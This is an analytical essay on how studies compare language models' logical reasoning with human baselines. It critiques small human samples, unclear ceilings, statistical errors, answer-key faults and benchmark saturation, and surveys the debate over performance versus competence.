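Psychologists distinguish what someone is able to do (competence) from what they actually do in a test (performance). Babies stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats without support, so they seem to know that things fall. Dropping their toys could suggest that they don't, but they do that because they can't control their hands well. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should look for similar obstacles before concluding that a machine lacks an ability.

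Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. That is better evidence of a real difference in language ability than a failure to speak would be.

Firestone's examples of machines come mostly from image recognition. One program, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently gave a pattern of bars the absurd-looking label "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with such programs more often than chance would predict.

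In a logic test, the conditions to match include instructions, practice, time and aids. Scratch paper gives a person an advantage over a model that must give only its answer, and a model that can run code has an advantage over a person without a computer. Identical conditions can also be unfair. Firestone notes that psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate both.

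In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and models could match verbs to subjects across nested clauses, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" must agree with "keys". People did better than the models on difficult sentences. But Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation.

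Lampinen, who also led the study of content effects, found that models given a few examples in the prompt did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people may also need practice to handle the most complex cases. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the training given to the people may have done the same.

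Giving models and people the same aids can be harder. Models can solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse with a scrambled alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without code. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet.

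This kind of defence could excuse any failure. To make it convincing, a researcher has to identify a specific obstacle and show that the failure disappears when that obstacle is removed, as Lampinen did.

### Who are the people?

The early study of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a human average of 83% on the newer LogiQA questions but did not describe the people tested. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) explain in *GLoRE*, a collection of logic tests that includes these questions, that five of the paper's co-authors answered 150 of them. The human average therefore reflects researchers who build logic tests rather than typical readers.

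The sample is also small. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a score of 83% on 150 questions, it runs from about 77% to 89%. The human average dropped three points from the older questions to the newer ones, but the true drop could therefore be as large as nine points.

The human averages listed for LogiQA 2.0, 86% in English and 88% in Chinese, are the same as those Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 for the original LogiQA. Researchers seem to have carried them over instead of testing people on the enlarged edition.

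Many papers also list a human "ceiling". *Logic Agent* (2024) gives a human average of 63% and a ceiling of 100% for ReClor, and 56% and 91% for AR-LSAT. GLoRE describes the ceiling as the participants' peak performance, which could mean the best person's score or the share of questions that at least one person got right. These can be very different. If five people each had an independent 63% chance of getting each question right, at least one would be right on about 99% of them.

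The choice of human score affects which models seem to surpass people. In 2021 *From LSAT* reported that its system had surpassed human performance on ReClor, where the human score was 63%, but made no such claim for LogiQA, where it was 86%. The choice of model score can matter just as much. GPT-4 scored 33% on AR-LSAT in the early study, well below the human average, and 74% in *Logic Agent*, well above it. *Logic Agent* put three solved examples in the prompt, but these probably don't explain the gap, since a worked example lowered GPT-4's score in *Lost in the Logic*.

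*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Logic researchers could adopt the same rules. *A2RBench* (2026), a test of abstract reasoning, comes closer than most to meeting them. It tested five computer-science PhD participants, five computer-science undergraduates and five other undergraduates, all on the same 108 tasks without a time limit. They scored 68.5% overall, compared with 39.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper warns against treating their score as a universal human level.

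### What can small samples show?

In LogiEval, Liu and colleagues compared the share of exam candidates who answered a question correctly with the models' accuracy, with seven trials in each row. They concluded that models reason differently from people, because the models solved some questions that people find hard and failed others of medium difficulty.

The first four columns below come from the paper. The last column gives the probability that, if the models' true success rate equalled the human rate, seven independent trials would produce a result at least as far from that rate as the observed one, in the same direction.

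| Human pass rate | Models' correct answers | 95% interval | Reported p-value | Chance if the rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 6 of 7 | 42–100% | 0.0032 | 0.02% |
| 31% | 0 of 7 | 0–35% | 1.0 | 7% |
| 41% | 7 of 7 | 59–100% | below 0.0001 | 0.2% |
| 63% | 0 of 7 | 0–35% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 85% | 7 of 7 | 59–100% | below 0.0001 | 32% |

The p-value in the last row must be wrong. A model with a true success rate of 85% would get seven out of seven right about a third of the time (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32), so this row shows no difference between models and people. The paper also says that models achieved "perfect mastery" of questions that 41% to 85% of people solve, but the models got none right in the 63% row.

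Three of the rows differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain, if the trials were independent. They may not have been, because Liu and colleagues tested seven models and each row could be a single question that all seven answered. Models share many mistakes, and one wrong entry in the answer key could make all seven appear to fail. LogiEval records human accuracy alongside its questions, so a comparison across the whole set would be much more informative than one of five rows.

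Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions. Its team used to say that this beat every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed out the claim. With so few people, the 1.8-point lead over Claude Fable was too small to mean much. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the human average would run from about 76% to 91%.

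Moreira (2025), in *Human-Level Reasoning?*, had many more people but only eight questions. The participants were 54 students and 26 professors in quantitative subjects, and they competed with 15 models. An answer earned full marks if it was correct and half marks if only the reasoning was. These are the average scores as percentages:

| Question | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adding days to a weekday | 80.3 | 83.1 |
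| 2. Continuing a pattern of repeated words | 66.6 | 86.2 |
| 3. Shifting letters in a code | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| 4. A sum whose answer is not among the options | 100 | 88.7 |
| 5. Finding a number for May | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| 6. Naming a month in Spanish | 100 | 31.2 |
| 7. Weekdays that switch between two languages | 26.7 | 73.7 |
| 8. Adding binary numbers | 66.6 | 70.0 |
| Average | 73.4 | 69.6 |

The models lead only because of the Spanish question. Without it, people lead 75.1% to 69.5%. If we treat the eight questions as a random sample of similar ones, the confidence interval for the models' lead runs from −24 to +32 points. Testing more people would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Moreira also ran each model twice and kept the better run.

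Question 5 also has more than one answer that fits the information given. In the original Portuguese, January is 17, February is 49 and March is 95. The expected answer for May is 254, which is the square of the month's number (25) followed by the number of letters in "maio" (4). Seven models answered 229, which comes from the formula 7n² + 11n − 1. That formula also gives the right values for the first three months. The marking is unclear too, because three models received the maximum total score although none of them answered 254.

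### Do people also miss some of the right options?

Liu and colleagues say that people don't tend to miss correct options in LogiHard the way models do. They cite the 30 graduate-level volunteers' score of 79.5% on 30 compound questions, which was more than twice the best model's.

Chance can't explain such a large gap. Even if all the volunteers had got the same questions right and wrong, so that there were effectively only 30 results, the interval for their score would run from about 64% to 95%. But the volunteers answered a fixed set of questions, while the models took an adaptive test, which tends to give harder questions to test-takers who are doing well. This lowers strong models' percentages, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

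The more specific claim, about selecting several options, has little support. The models scored 19 points lower when several options were correct than when only one was, but Liu and colleagues don't break down the volunteers' scores this way. If half of the volunteers' questions had several correct options, the volunteers could have scored 90% on the single-answer questions and 69% on the others. That 21-point drop would be about as large as the models', though much smaller in proportion to the volunteers' score.

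To find out whether people also stop early, as the models did, Liu and colleagues would need to ask volunteers to write down their reasoning or judge each option separately.

### Faults in the tests

Errors in a test's answer key can make a comparison unfair. On FOLIO's validation set, a perfect reasoner would score only about 92% because some labels are wrong, yet the computer-science students who served as FOLIO's expert baseline scored about 96%. Either the students' questions had fewer wrong labels, or the students made some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels. In the second case, a model could reason better than the students and still score lower.

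LLMEval's Chinese logic benchmark, LLMEval-Logic, is built more carefully. The solver Z3 checks the answers using a formal version of each problem, and a handwritten checklist is used to check whether that version keeps the original relations, constraints and question. The checklist matters because a solver can confirm the answer to one reading of an ambiguous sentence without detecting another. Careful readers can also help find ambiguity. If they disagree about what a sentence means, as they might with the rule about Aurora and the videodisks, the question is faulty and neither the models' nor the people's scores on it mean much.

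The model and human scores must also count the same thing. On LLMEval's harder set, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 76% of individual questions correctly but only 37.5% of items, because each item has about five questions and all must be right. Comparing the 37.5% with a human score on individual questions would be misleading.

Remaining faults in a test matter more once it is saturated, because errors in the answer key can account for much of the difference between high scores. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On 27 of them, at least one model had reached 80%. The other 25 were mostly recent, with 15 from 2025 and eight from 2024. The 80% threshold for saturation is loose, since a test can still separate models above that level, but the figures show how quickly new tests became easy.

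The same happened with logic tests. In an updated version of GLoRE, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 93.8% on ReClor and 92.4% on AR-LSAT, slightly above AR-LSAT's human "ceiling" of 91%. Both sets had been public for years, so contamination may have raised the scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a score of 180, the maximum on the exam. The median for people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174. The exam can't measure how far a model's ability extends beyond a perfect score.

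### What does a high score justify saying?

One position is that behaviour is the only fair standard. Law schools don't ask how an applicant's brain found the answers, so it seems unfair to ask more of a model with the same score. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* similarly argues that the exam is a clean measure of reasoning for models as well as people.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to inferring wider ability from a score. As Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* explains, a person who does one intellectually demanding task well can probably do many others, but we can't assume this of a machine. GPT-4's high LSAT percentile and low scores on logic games support Brooks. The exam score can still be right, but researchers have to test a model's other abilities instead of inferring them.

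Others hold that the process matters. Arkoudas requires the right answer for the right reasons. In GLoRE, Liu and colleagues argue that models' uneven scores suggest that they rely on superficial features, whereas people who master a pattern of reasoning can apply it robustly. This comparison is too generous to people, many of whom solve Wason's puzzle when it is about drinking ages but fail the same puzzle with letters and numbers. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

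Whether a model's process is general is a separate question from whether it is human-like. Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. They argue that a model that only looks up memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle new ones, but a model with a general method is, even if no person adds that way. They call the refusal to accept the second model as competent "mechanistic chauvinism".

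The most defensible reason to care about how a model reaches its answers seems to be that no finite set of questions can rule out a method that fails on larger or stranger problems. Answers alone can reveal much about the method, since a system that only looks up stored answers will fail on new sums. But checking the steps of a proof, or studying a model's internal states, can give some evidence about cases that nobody has tested.

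A third position is that "reasoning" covers several abilities, and that researchers should report a score for each. Deveci and Ataman call for measures suited to each type of reasoning, including its intermediate steps and kinds of error. In LogicSkills, for example, a single average would have hidden the gap between GPT-4o's scores on validity and countermodels.

Scoring each ability separately requires more questions. A researcher needs about 250 questions per ability to estimate a score near 80% to within five points either way. LogiHard's volunteers answered 30 questions, GLoRE's co-authors answered 150, and Moreira's study had only one question on abductive reasoning.
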